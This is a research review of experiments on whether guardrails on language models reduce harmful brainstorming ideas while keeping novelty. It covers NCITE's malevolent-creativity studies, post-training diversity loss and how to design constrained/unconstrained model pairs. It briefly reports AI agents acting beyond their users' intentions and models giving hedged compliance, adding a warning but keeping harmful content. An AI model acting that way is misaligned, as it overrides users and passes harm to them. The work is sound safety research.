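# Testing whether guardrails on a language model reduce harmful ideas while preserving novelty

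## What the experiments ask, and the terms they use

A guardrail is anything a developer adds to a language model to stop or soften harmful output. Many people brainstorm with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and these models can also suggest harmful ideas, such as ways to get even with a neighbour. To test how a guardrail affects the ideas, researchers can set an open problem, either to people working with a chatbot or to the model alone, and compare two versions: the constrained model, which has the guardrail under test, and the unconstrained model, in which that guardrail is absent or much weaker. Raters then score the ideas for harm and for novelty (psychologists call it originality), which means how unusual an idea is compared with a stated reference set. *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity* (Hunter and Elson, 2025) reports a set of studies at the University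 of Nebraska at Omaha that used such a pair of assistants.

The experiments test whether the guardrail reduces harmful ideas and whether it preserves novelty. Either claim can be true while the other is false. A model that refused every request would produce no harmful ideas but also no novel ones, while a guardrail that had no effect would preserve novelty without reducing harm. A good result on only one of the two measures may therefore be weak evidence that the guardrail works.

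If novelty means, for the moment, the novelty of harmless ideas, the result can fall out in four ways.

| Harmful ideas | Novelty of harmless ideas | What it means for someone choosing a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer or milder | About the same | Both claims hold. The guardrail is worth having, at least for tasks like the one in the experiment. |
| Fewer or milder | Lower | A trade. The choice depends on who uses the tool and what a dull suggestion costs them. |
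| No change | About the same | The guardrail has no visible effect. Keeping it may give false comfort. |
| No change | Lower | All cost and no benefit. Drop it or redesign it. |

People will disagree about whether the trade in the second row is worth making, and no experiment can settle that. A company that runs a homework helper for children may be happy to accept duller suggestions that crime writers might reject. Before they see any data, the experimenters also have to set a number for the largest loss they would still count as "about the same".

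### Three kinds of guardrail

Safety training changes the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Some of this training teaches the model to decline requests or soften its answers. For example, if a user asks for a cutting joke about a colleague's haircut, the model might write a kind one instead.

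A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service writes and the software places before every conversation. It doesn't change the model itself. For example, a toy shop might tell its assistant to suggest only gifts suitable for children under ten.

A filter is a separate program that checks text going into or coming out of the model. For instance, a school's story-writing tool might hold back any story that contains a swear word.

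These differences matter when testing whether guardrails preserve novelty. An output filter passes or blocks ideas without changing them, so it can reduce novelty only by mistakenly blocking harmless ones. A system prompt applies to every conversation, including harmless ones, and may make the model more cautious in all of them. Safety training has the broadest effect because it changes the weights the model uses to compute every answer. A good result for a filter is therefore no evidence that safety training would do as well.

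Safety training in particular gives some reason to worry, because developers usually do it as part of alignment, or post-training, which seems to narrow what models produce. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions and write helpful answers. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with and without alignment on open-ended requests. The unaligned (base) model's answers were 3.15 times more diverse, but the aligned model's answers scored 5.95 times higher on quality.

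Those large gaps don't bear directly on the claim, because the study measured set diversity (how much the ideas in a collection differ from one another) rather than novelty. A model that returned the same original idea every time could score high on novelty and close to zero on set diversity. The two versions also differ in many ways besides safety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that the narrowing is already strong after instruction tuning, the first stage of alignment, and that base models also converge on particular answers under certain prompts. The guardrail may therefore not be the cause of the variety lost between a base model and a finished product.

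*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) tested how novelty itself changed when it raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Novelty scores stayed fairly flat for several heavily aligned models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 4 Scout, while smaller or less aligned models gained more. The paper offers this as support for a hypothesis that alignment restricts the range of output. The result can hardly do more than support it, because the comparison doesn't separate less aligned models from smaller ones.

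One study suggests that training a model for novelty may also make its answers more harmful. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on human ratings of creative answers, with extra weight in some versions for novelty, diversity and surprise. The tuned models became more novel, but the researchers noticed that they also gave more unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompts did not call for them. They report this as an impression and give no count. Their collection of ratings also includes answers to tests of harmful creativity, so the training data may have caused the change, rather than novelty itself. Still, they conclude that nobody yet knows how to optimise a model for creativity and keep its guardrails intact. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) likewise describes making AI safe without making it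 uniform as an understudied problem.

### Malevolent and negative creativity

The vocabulary for harmful ideas comes from psychology. Ideation means producing ideas in response to an open problem, before anyone chooses, plans or carries out any of them. Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both novel and useful, and for a long time they assumed that useful meant good. James and Taylor (2010) point out in *Positive Creativity and Negative Creativity (and Unintended Consequences)* that usefulness is subjective, and that what is useful to one person may harm another. A harmful idea can therefore be creative under the usual definition.

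In *Malevolent Creativity*, Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley (2008) treated creativity intended to cause harm as a separate concept. They argued that it follows the same principles as benevolent creativity and differs only in its purpose, so researchers can study the work of terrorists and criminals with tools developed for creative products. The topic has since grown, and by July 2025 the Scopus database listed 182 papers on "dark creativity", the umbrella term, according to the theory article *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (2025).

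Malevolent creativity means producing ideas that are both original and intended to harm someone. Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg (2026), in *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity*, describe a range from malicious pranks to terrorism. Their definition also includes original ideas for gaining an advantage through manipulation or threat, which makes it slightly broader than harm for its own sake.

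In negative creativity, the harm is a by-product. The theory article gives the example of an employee who finds an ingenious way to skip work at colleagues' expense. It classes ingeniously sabotaging a colleague to get a promotion as malevolent creativity. Older papers need careful reading because the terms have shifted. Tadik, Bahar and Runco (2025), in *The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity*, cite an earlier definition of negative creativity as setting out to hurt or obstruct people, or to gain something unfairly. That definition includes intent, which later writers leave out.

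This distinction matters when testing a guardrail. A rater who sees only the text of an idea cannot tell what its author intended. If the instructions call for revenge, the task itself supplies the intent. If the instructions are neutral, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, a dangerous suggestion may be unintended, and a count of such suggestions may measure negative creativity even if it is labeled malevolent creativity. A guardrail could work well against open requests for harm and entirely miss harmful ideas that arise without intent.

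Researchers also disagree about whether creativity itself has a dark side. Mark Runco, a psychologist of creativity and a co-author of the paper with Tadik and Bahar, holds that it does not, because creativity is a tool and the darkness lies in the values and decisions of whoever uses it. The evidence from people fits this fairly well. People who do better on verbal tests of idea generation also tend to produce more malevolent ideas, and brain activity looks similar in the two kinds of task. But Ceballos and colleagues note that general creativity mainly predicts how many harmful ideas a person produces and is unrelated to the emotional and personality factors that also matter, so ability cannot be the whole explanation.

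If something similar is true of language models, a guardrail that weakened the general ability to come up with unusual ideas would reduce harmless novelty along with harm. A guardrail that responded to the purpose of a request could, in principle, reduce only the harm. Evidence from human brains and questionnaires cannot show which effect a given guardrail has, which is a good reason to run the experiment.

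### From a problem to an act

Having a harmful idea is also different from acting on it. *Malevolent Creativity and Malevolent Innovation* (2022) uses "malevolent creativity" for generating such ideas and "malevolent innovation" for implementing them, and describes the link between the two as tenuous. Psychologists describe the several steps between them with a stage model of creative work. Versions of the model differ in detail, but five stages are enough here.

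The first stage of the work is defining the problem. Real problems are vague at first, and *Creativity and Connection* describes this stage as giving structure to an ill-defined problem and so identifying the goal. How people define the problem can determine whether they consider harm at all. In one revenge task from the Graz laboratory, a neighbour promises money for help with renovating a flat and then denies the arrangement. Some participants ignored the instruction to think of harm and redefined the problem instead. One wrote that the real trouble was not having got the deal in writing.

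The next stage is gathering information. Some modern lists don't treat it as a separate stage, but *The Creative Process and Emotions of Pupils in a Training Context* summarises an older four-stage model, built on the accounts of eminent artists and scientists, that includes it in the first stage, preparation. People then generate ideas and evaluate them, which includes forecasting how each would turn out. A person might judge the most extreme revenge idea to be the most effective but still expect a milder one to succeed because it is less risky. The last stage is implementing an idea, which is the only stage where anyone gets hurt.

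A chatbot could make a difference at any of these points. *Harnessing Harm* (d’Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2025) goes through the stages from problem construction to implementation planning and discusses how AI might affect each. It calls idea generation arguably the least consequential stage. An experiment that collects and rates lists of ideas mainly covers the middle of this sequence. It would miss the effect of a guardrail that mainly steered users towards a different definition of their problem, unless the ratings allowed for that. It would also miss the effect of one that left the ideas alone but withheld help with planning.

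### Whose novelty

Much of a brainstorming tool's value for harmless work is the novelty of its ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) tabulates experiments in which people or models produced research proposals, product ideas and business concepts, and in several, human judges scored the results for novelty. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) cites surveys in which most users believe that language models enhance their creativity. Whether or not they are right, a guardrail that made suggestions more ordinary would take away something they value.

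Novelty also helps a person who means harm, because others cannot easily anticipate or prevent what they have never seen. The chapter *Malevolent Innovation* (2010) adds that this advantage decays with use, and gives the attacks of September 11, 2001 as its example. By the time the fourth plane was hijacked, the method was no longer novel, so the passengers responded quite differently and the attack was much less effective. This is a single case interpreted afterwards, so it illustrates the idea but does not prove it.

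An idea can be harmful without being novel. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Attackers often prefer such methods because they are dependable. A guardrail that made harmful ideas less novel but no less harmful would therefore give only modest protection. Raters also need to score harm and novelty separately, because a low score on one doesn't imply a low score on the other.

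Preserving novelty is a benefit only when the ideas are harmless, so a single novelty score for everything the participants wrote can make a guardrail look better or worse than it is. If a guardrail halves the number of harmful ideas and the remaining harmful ones are as original as before, it would be accurate to report that their novelty was preserved, but this would be a bad result. If the constrained model answers a request for revenge with sensible, familiar advice about talking things over, average novelty would fall without the loss of anything worth keeping.

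An experiment therefore has to state which ideas it measures the novelty of. These could be the harmful ideas that still get through, where a fall in novelty is welcome, or the harmless ideas people produce in answer to a harmful request, such as an unexpected way of making peace with a neighbour. But someone choosing a guardrail for a brainstorming tool mostly needs to know how it affects the novelty of answers to harmless requests, such as a request for bakery names, and an experiment that only uses requests for revenge doesn't measure that.

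## The first experiments with constrained and unconstrained assistants

The closest work to a direct test comes from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that works with the US Department of Homeland Security. Samuel Hunter, a psychologist who studies malevolent creativity, and Joel Elson, who studies collaboration technology, lead the work. The group's peer-reviewed article on the subject, by d'Amato and colleagues, is a review and reports no experiment. Its findings on people who work with AI appear in a poster and the abstracts of two reports, which give far less detail than a journal article.

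### A prank against a rival team

The first study appeared as a poster, *AI Made Me Do It?*, in June 2024. Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online research. The participants read about a social threat from a fictional opposing team and then had to think up a prank against that team.

Earlier work gives some reason to expect harmful ideas from such a task. PsyPost's *Social threat unlocks the dark side of creativity, study finds* (2019) describes experiments by Matthijs Baas and colleagues in which people under social threat suggested more aggressive uses for a brick and negotiating tactics that were also more aggressive. The rival team in the task also gives people a group of their own to defend. *Malevolent Creativity as Parochial Altruism?* (2023), which NCITE lists among its publications, argues that people may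 be willing to take personal risks to harm outsiders if this helps their own group.

Theobald and colleagues assigned participants to one of three conditions. The chatbot group (64 people) used an assistant modelled on ChatGPT. The avatar group (47 people) typed questions to a virtual character, which answered aloud. The control group (69 people) had a digital notebook for jotting down ideas and no AI. Everyone had five minutes to gather information before describing their prank in detail.

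The researchers expected AI to make the pranks more original, better and more harmful. But the notebook group came up with the more harmful ideas, and the difference was statistically significant. The poster gives no average scores or effect sizes, so the size of the difference is unclear. It also doesn't specify whether "more harmful ideas" means a higher average rating or more pranks above some threshold.

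Theobald and colleagues also looked at what people used the AI for:

| Use of the AI | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | More original ideas. With the chatbot, the ideas were of lower quality than with the avatar. |
| Generating ideas | Less original and lower-quality ideas than when people used AI to gather information. With the chatbot, participants also felt less positive. |
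| Evaluating ideas | More harmful ideas with the chatbot. |

The last row, which links asking for evaluation to more harm among chatbot users, is compatible with the main result that the chatbot group's pranks were less harmful than the notebook group's. In an invented example, the notebook group's pranks average 3.0 for harm. A third of the chatbot users ask the chatbot to evaluate their ideas, and their pranks average 2.8, while the other chatbot users' pranks average 2.2. The chatbot group then averages 2.4, which is lower than the notebook group. In this example, even the users who ask for evaluation produce less harmful pranks than the notebook group, but the poster doesn't give the real figures, so their pranks could have been more harmful.

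The poster also doesn't show that feedback from a chatbot makes a prank nastier, because the only assignment it describes is to a tool. People apparently chose how to use the tool, and anyone who asked the chatbot to evaluate an idea within those five minutes must already have had one. These people may have been the most eager participants, or they may have thought of something nasty early on and wanted a second opinion. The chatbot's comments may also have helped them make their pranks nastier. To find out, an experimenter would have to decide who uses the chatbot for evaluation. The answer matters for guardrails because one that blocks requests for harmful ideas may still let users get comments on harmful ideas of their own.

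Theobald and colleagues conclude that using publicly available AI "prevented harmful ideation". "Reduced" would be safer, since a finding that the notebook group's ideas were more harmful doesn't imply that the other groups' ideas were harmless.

A bigger problem for studying guardrails is that the experiment had no unconstrained model. The chatbot was modelled on ChatGPT, so it presumably had the usual guardrails, and these may have steered people towards milder pranks. But there are other explanations. Typing questions and reading the answers takes time, which the notebook group could spend thinking about how to get back at the other team. The chatbot may have suggested stock pranks that people adopted because they were readily available. People may also behave better when they have to put a nasty request into words for someone or something that will reply. A chatbot without guardrails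 would share most of these features, so adding one would have shown how much of the difference was due to the guardrails, provided that the two versions differed in nothing else.

The poster is even less informative about novelty. The only overall difference it reports between people with and without AI is in harm, but an experiment with groups of this size could easily miss a modest loss of originality. People had more original ideas when they used AI to gather information, but this finding is about how they used the tool and doesn't show whether a guardrail made it worse. Every participant was trying to think of a prank, so the results don't show how a guardrail affects originality in harmless work such as naming a bakery.

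Theobald and colleagues also conclude that AI is not more creative than people and cannot replace human creativity. They base this on the finding that people did better when they used AI for information than when they used it for ideas. But the experiment did not include any ideas from a model working alone, so it could not have shown this. Even if it had, the result would only be about the AI of 2024.

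### Adding an unconstrained tool

The March 2025 report by Hunter and Elson includes the comparison missing from the poster. In these studies, people used language models to gather information while coming up with ideas both novel and harmful, again in response to a social threat. Hunter and Elson found that the constrained tool suppressed the generation of harmful ideas.

This is the group's most direct evidence that a guardrail reduces harmful ideas, and it fits the poster's result. Its strength is hard to judge because the abstract doesn't give the number of studies or participants, the models, the exact task, the rating method or the size of the effect, and no journal version seems to have appeared. Readers also can't check whether the two tools differed in anything besides their guardrails.

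The point of comparison is also unclear. "Suppressed" could mean that people with the constrained tool had fewer harmful ideas than they would have had without AI. It could also mean that they had about as many, while people with the unconstrained tool had more. The constrained tool is better than no AI only under the first reading. Under the second, the guardrail just prevents a harm that the tool would otherwise add, and taking the tool away would work equally well. The poster's results favour the first reading, since people with a chatbot had fewer harmful ideas than people with a notebook. But that was a separate experiment, perhaps with a different model, so comparing the two provides only weak evidence.

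Hunter and Elson write only one thing about novelty, which is that AI's effect on how novel and how harmful ideas are depends on "the extent to which it is constrained". Taken literally, this counts against the claim that the guardrail preserved novelty, because if novelty were the same with both tools, it would not depend on how constrained the tool was. But the sentence covers novelty and harm together, and they might have written it even if they had found a large effect on harm and hardly any on novelty.

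The sentence also doesn't state the direction of the effect. The constrained tool may have made ideas less novel by offering safe, familiar suggestions, or it may equally have made them more novel by refusing to help with the obvious revenge, so that people had to think of something else. "Extent" suggests a scale, but the report's title mentions only constrained and unconstrained tools. Comparing only those two can't show whether a lightly constrained tool would fall halfway between them or behave like one of them.

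The abstract also mentions no harmless task, so even if novelty were clearly equal, a company still would not know whether a guardrail would make its brainstorming tool less original.

In Hunter and Elson's experiment, the constrained tool suppressed the generation of ideas. They take this to suggest that ethical safeguards "can prevent attacks from being planned", which goes further than an experiment about ideas allows. The abstract doesn't report that anyone planned an attack or was stopped from planning one. Baas was more careful about his own experiments with bricks and negotiations. He told PsyPost that it is "a big leap" from those results to malevolent creativity in the real world, and that other factors must determine whether someone comes up with a novel terrorist attack, let alone carries it out.

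Participants in an experiment also have to use the assistant they are given, whereas outside the laboratory a person who gets nowhere with one can try another. A guardrail on one product could therefore reduce the harmful ideas people get from that product without reducing the number a determined person gets overall. NCITE's researchers are aware of the alternatives. Hunter and d'Amato discuss the malicious use of specialised, unconstrained language models in an NCITE podcast (2025), and the project held a workshop on uncensored models with lawmakers in Washington in April 2026.

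The claim about attacks also assumes that AI contributes to them. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability. A smaller improvement would leave less harm for a guardrail to prevent.

### Agents that exceed the user's intentions

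In the prank experiment, people consulted a chatbot or an avatar for a few minutes and then described their prank themselves. An AI agent can take over more of the work because it can plan, make decisions and act on its own. In *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity*, d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2026) studied people who handed harmful planning tasks to such an agent. They were especially interested in what happens when the agent starts to act in ways that conflict with or go beyond the user's intentions.

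They found that people's trust in the agent, and their willingness to act on what it produced, depended heavily on whether it had behaved as they expected. They also found that the desire to implement an idea varied with the situation and with what the agent produced, while trust was based on attitudes people already held. These findings seem slightly inconsistent, because trust based on long-held attitudes should not depend heavily on how an agent behaves in one session. Perhaps the attitudes set the starting level of trust and the agent's behaviour changes it somewhat. The abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes that would help settle this.

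The study is relevant to guardrails because it examines people's desire to implement an idea, which is one step closer to acting than having the idea, although it is still only a desire expressed in a study. Judging by the abstract, the study does not test guardrails themselves. But if that desire depends on what the system produces, a guardrail that changes the output could also affect how willing people are to go ahead.

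The other connection is that a guardrail often makes a system act against its user's intentions, as when a user asks for help with revenge and gets a refusal. Such a refusal might put people off the whole idea, or it might only make them trust that system less, in which case they might turn to a different one. The result from d'Amato and colleagues doesn't show which happens, because they don't report which kinds of conflict they studied.

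In its September 2025 project summary, NCITE announced two experiments on agents and robots that would vary how strongly people identify with their group and whether they see themselves as defending or attacking. The project would also compare people who use AI for information or planning with people who let it generate the ideas. The researchers expected access to these systems to increase both malevolent ideation and the novelty of the harmful ideas when people identified strongly with their group and felt justified. The 2026 abstract doesn't report whether this happened. The prediction shouldn't be treated as a result, because the same researchers expected AI to increase harm in the prank experiment and found less harm with AI than without it.

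There is little real-world evidence to compare with these studies. *Next-Generation Terrorism* (d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports several cases of malign use of agents, but it describes the current base rate as low, and the further uses it forecasts are hypothetical.

### A planned experiment with a neutral task

The group's next experiment could partly fill the gap on novelty. According to NCITE's page for the current project, participants will get either a malevolent or a neutral task, and either a censored or an uncensored AI, making four combinations. The page gives no results.

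Comparing the censored and uncensored AI among people given the malevolent task shows how the guardrail affects harm. The same comparison among people given the neutral task can show how it affects the novelty of harmless ideas, but only if the researchers have those ideas rated for novelty. There is no mention of such ratings on the page.

The researchers also plan to analyse the prompts that participants write, which could help explain why people with an uncensored AI might end up with more harmful ideas. Comparing only the finished ideas would not show whether the AI gave more harmful answers to the same requests, or whether participants discovered that it never refuses and started asking for worse things.

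A further experiment will vary the AI's apparent personality, making it more or less agreeable, open or conscientious. A model that warns users and declines requests probably comes across as more conscientious than one that doesn't. If an AI's tone alone changes how harmful people's ideas are, some of the guardrail effect that Hunter and Elson found may come from tone rather than from what the tool withheld.

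The project's stated purpose assumes that uncensored AI, like AI in robots and vehicles, will "lower the barriers" for people who want to think up new kinds of attack and carry them out. The experiment ought to test whether uncensored systems do this. The description also doesn't mention a group without AI. If the censored and uncensored groups differ, it may again be unclear which of them has moved away from what people would have thought of on their own.

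## Making two models that differ only in the guardrail

Researchers can attribute a difference in ideas to a guardrail only if nothing else about the two models could explain it. If the constrained model is also larger or writes longer answers, that might be the cause instead. Hunter and Elson do not state in their abstract whether their two tools differ in such ways. Such differences are hard to avoid because almost every practical way of getting a pair of models changes something besides the guardrail.

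### Two different products

The easiest comparison is between two chatbots from different companies, one strict and one permissive. It can show that users of one product come up with more harmful ideas than users of the other, which is of some use to people choosing a chatbot. But the products also differ in size, training data, writing style and much else, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the stricter company relaxed its guardrails.

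These other differences can be very large. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models, using 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a riddle. It counted how many of the ten were different enough that someone who had seen one would still benefit from seeing another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers, and the very small Llama 3.2-1B averaged 6.74. Someone who used these two as the constrained and unconstrained models might conclude that guardrails remove about three quarters of a model's variety.

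But size may explain much of that gap. Within Google's Gemma 2 family, the version with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) averaged 5.66 distinct answers, while the versions with 9 and 27 billion averaged 3.25 and 3.03. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which gave slightly more varied answers than its smaller version, so researchers can't correct for size by subtracting a fixed amount. The small Llama's variety also wasn't very useful to a user. It gave more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o but scored 2.81 out of 10 on a measure that combines variety with quality, compared with GPT-4o's 3.27.

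### A base model and its post-trained version

Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version controls for size and original training text, but not for most differences in how the models answer. A base model continues text, so if someone asks it for ten bakery names, it may write ten names or nine more requests for names. Post-training teaches it to do the task, but also changes its tone and the usual length of its answers. So if the base model produces fewer harmful ideas than expected, it may just have failed to answer, and if its ideas look more novel, some of them may be off topic.

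*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) provides the best evidence on novelty from such a pair. West and Potts held poetry contests between a Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters and two post-trained versions of it. In each contest, the three models wrote five four-line poems each on one topic (coffee, sleep, weather or smartphones), and people recruited online compared the poems in pairs. A base-model poem won on originality in all four contests. If all the poems had been equally original, this would have happened about once in 81 tries, so it probably wasn't luck, though four topics make a small sample.

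The base model never won on pleasantness and won only one of the four contests on overall preference. Its poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference, the worst of the three models. West and Potts think models may lose originality because developers commonly train them on people's preferences, and people prefer pleasant poems. If so, the loss comes from making models likeable, and a developer could remove every guardrail without getting the originality back.

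The models also played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew how likely they were to make each move, so they had to be unpredictable to do well. The 70-billion-parameter base model's win rate minus its loss rate was -15.0 percentage points, compared with -50.1 for Meta's own post-trained version. Rock-paper-scissors involves nothing to refuse, so refusals can't explain the difference, although safety training might still have contributed indirectly.

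The sampling in the poetry test shows why a base model makes an awkward comparison. West and Potts kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model, so the judges never saw the failed attempts. That makes sense for comparing poems, but in a brainstorming experiment people would have to deal with the failures, and the number of ideas they got from each model would depend partly on how well it follows instructions.

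### How much variety post-training removes

A fair amount of research shows that post-training makes a model's answers more alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that researchers widely attribute such effects to post-training "driven by safety objectives". One of the works it cites in support is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an influential study whose main result has nothing to do with safety.

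Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned only by imitating example summaries (supervised fine-tuning). Another was trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to write answers that score well with a second model trained on people's preferences. They then sampled 16 summaries from each version for each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though not in their logical content. The preferences were about the quality of the summaries, not their safety, so the training made the model less varied even without a safety objective.

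In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected their measures were at fault, because the measures suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which can distort most diversity scores. The result for summaries may therefore not carry over to longer answers.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of output diversity at each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a snapshot after each stage. All the versions they tested have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model. The table gives the average change in how much the answers differ in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

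| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | the only stage | 93% |

The Think models were trained on reasoning written by only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this narrow source explains the steep first drop in diversity. The Instruct route started from the first Think snapshot and added examples from a broader set of sources, which restored some of the lost diversity. RL-Zero skipped both early stages and was trained only with rewards, such as those for correct answers to maths problems.

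The study doesn't include a version trained without safety examples, so it can't show how much of the lost diversity is due to safety training. It does show that the choice of teachers, which has little to do with safety, can have a large effect. An experimenter who compared the Olmo base model with the finished Instruct model and attributed the whole difference to the guardrail would conclude, without good grounds, that guardrails remove two thirds of a model's diversity.

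Some of the lost diversity was also of no use to the user. A base model's answers to a programming problem differ partly because many are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10 percent of the fall in diversity remained on one programming test, but about 83 percent remained on a test of following format instructions. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on preferences keep more diversity among their high-quality answers. Bakery names have no correct answers, but some suggestions are unusable, and a comparison that counts those as novel will favour the less capable model.

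Variety is valuable in itself for stories, and the finished Think and Instruct models lost much of it. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

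In the Olmo results, preference training lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct models but by only 4 in the Think models, apparently because the Think models had little left to lose. Researchers testing a guardrail could therefore also make the opposite mistake. If they add it to a model that already gives nearly the same ten ideas every time, they may find no loss of diversity and wrongly expect the same in a more varied model. This problem could be common. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) as showing that aligned models of many families and sizes produce very similar answers.

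Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, come closer to testing safety training itself. They took LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and trained it further with each of four methods, using 9,686 general examples and 10,796 about safety. The combined diversity score was similar across the methods, but the measure based on meaning suggested that the extra training had generally reduced diversity. Every method used both sets of examples, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the safety examples from that of the general ones. Another version trained only on the general examples would have helped to separate them.

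### Leaving out only the safety training

Developers sometimes keep a research version of a model that has learned to follow instructions but has had no training to refuse. This version is probably the best one to compare with the released model when testing safety training. Both start from the same base model, and both can hold a conversation, so people can brainstorm with either.

The two versions still differ in other ways. The developer may have stopped work on the research version earlier and never polished it. The released model usually comes inside a product with its own system prompt and filters, so comparing the research version with the product would test three guardrails at once. Outside researchers rarely have access to research versions, so other groups can't easily repeat the experiment.

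Safety training may also change the model's tone and the length of its answers. Whether this is a flaw in the comparison depends on what the experimenters want to know. A company deciding whether to release the safer version wants to know the total effect, including the effect of a more cautious tone. A researcher who wants to know whether withholding information reduces harmful ideas needs to separate that effect from the effect of tone, which is hard to do with safety training alone. NCITE's planned experiment on the AI's apparent personality could help separate them.

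Researchers without access to a developer's models can train their own pair from an open model. Both versions would get the same general examples in the same order. The constrained version would also get safety examples, and the unconstrained version would get an equal number of harmless examples of similar length. Without these, the unconstrained version would get less training. Training each version several times would also be worthwhile, since two runs of the same recipe don't give identical models.

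*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can reduce a model's safety, and that changes to such examples could raise or lower it. The version trained on harmless replacements instead of safety examples may therefore be more or less permissive than the model it started from, and the researchers have to measure the difference.

The training stage that includes the safety examples may matter too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training have different effects on different kinds of diversity. Even if a pair of models shows that safety examples in supervised fine-tuning don't reduce novelty, safety rewards in reinforcement learning could still reduce it.

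### Adding a guardrail to a permissive model

Another approach is to start with a model that rarely refuses and add the guardrail to it. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) did this in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, using public versions of four small open models that other people had already modified to refuse less. They chose these versions because a standard model's own safety training would have made it hard to tell what effect the new guardrail had.

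Chacón Menke and Tan adapted their guardrail from constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. After the model answered a request, they instructed it to check whether its answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, and then to rewrite the answer in light of that criticism. They used 90 harmful requests, 15 from each of six categories, and a separate program to judge whether each answer was harmful.

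| Model | Harmful answers before self-critique | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion parameters) | 46.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 70.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 58.9% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 81.1% | 56.7% |

The same guardrail removed about four fifths of the harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1 but less than a third from Qwen2.5. Qwen often failed to identify its first answer as harmful, and occasionally its revision was worse. Sometimes a model only added a warning and left the harmful content in place (hedged compliance). Testing only one of the four models could easily have misled the researchers about the method.

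All four models were supposed to be permissive, but in the "before" column DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the requests. It may still have declined some of them, or it may have attempted to answer them and failed. Researchers who need an unconstrained model for their experiment should find out which happened.

Comparing the permissive version with and without a new guardrail has an advantage over comparing it with the original release. Suppressing refusals may damage a model in other ways. The original doesn't have this damage, so it may seem more novel or more useful for a reason unrelated to its guardrails. When researchers add a new guardrail to the permissive version, both models have the damage. However, the result only shows what a guardrail does alone. In a commercial product, it would be one layer among several and might prevent less additional harm.

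Chacón Menke and Tan didn't measure novelty or use harmless requests, so their results bear only on harm. But harmless answers may have been at risk too. While developing the instructions, the researchers found it crucial to tell the model to recommend refusal only "if necessary", because otherwise it wrongly criticised harmless answers.

Testing novelty this way would also require a different comparison. Only the revised answers had been criticised and rewritten, and rewriting might make an idea clearer or more conventional whatever the criticism is about. A better unconstrained model would also criticise and rewrite its answers, but it would be told to look for something unrelated to harm, such as spelling mistakes.

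### Switching a filter or system prompt on and off

A filter or a system prompt can be the cleanest guardrail to test because the model itself stays the same. An output filter allows an almost perfect comparison in an experiment with a model alone. Researchers can generate one set of ideas, rate them all, and then see which ones the filter would have blocked. Both conditions use the same ideas, so differences in knowledge or style can't affect the result.

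This is harder to do with people, because someone who is told that the software has blocked an answer may rephrase the request, give up on the chatbot or get annoyed. Conversations with and without the filter then diverge. These reactions are effects of the filter, so they belong in the result, but the researchers need a separate group of people for each condition. They also need to know what the service does after it blocks an answer, because if it generates another one without telling the user, the filter replaces ideas instead of only removing them.

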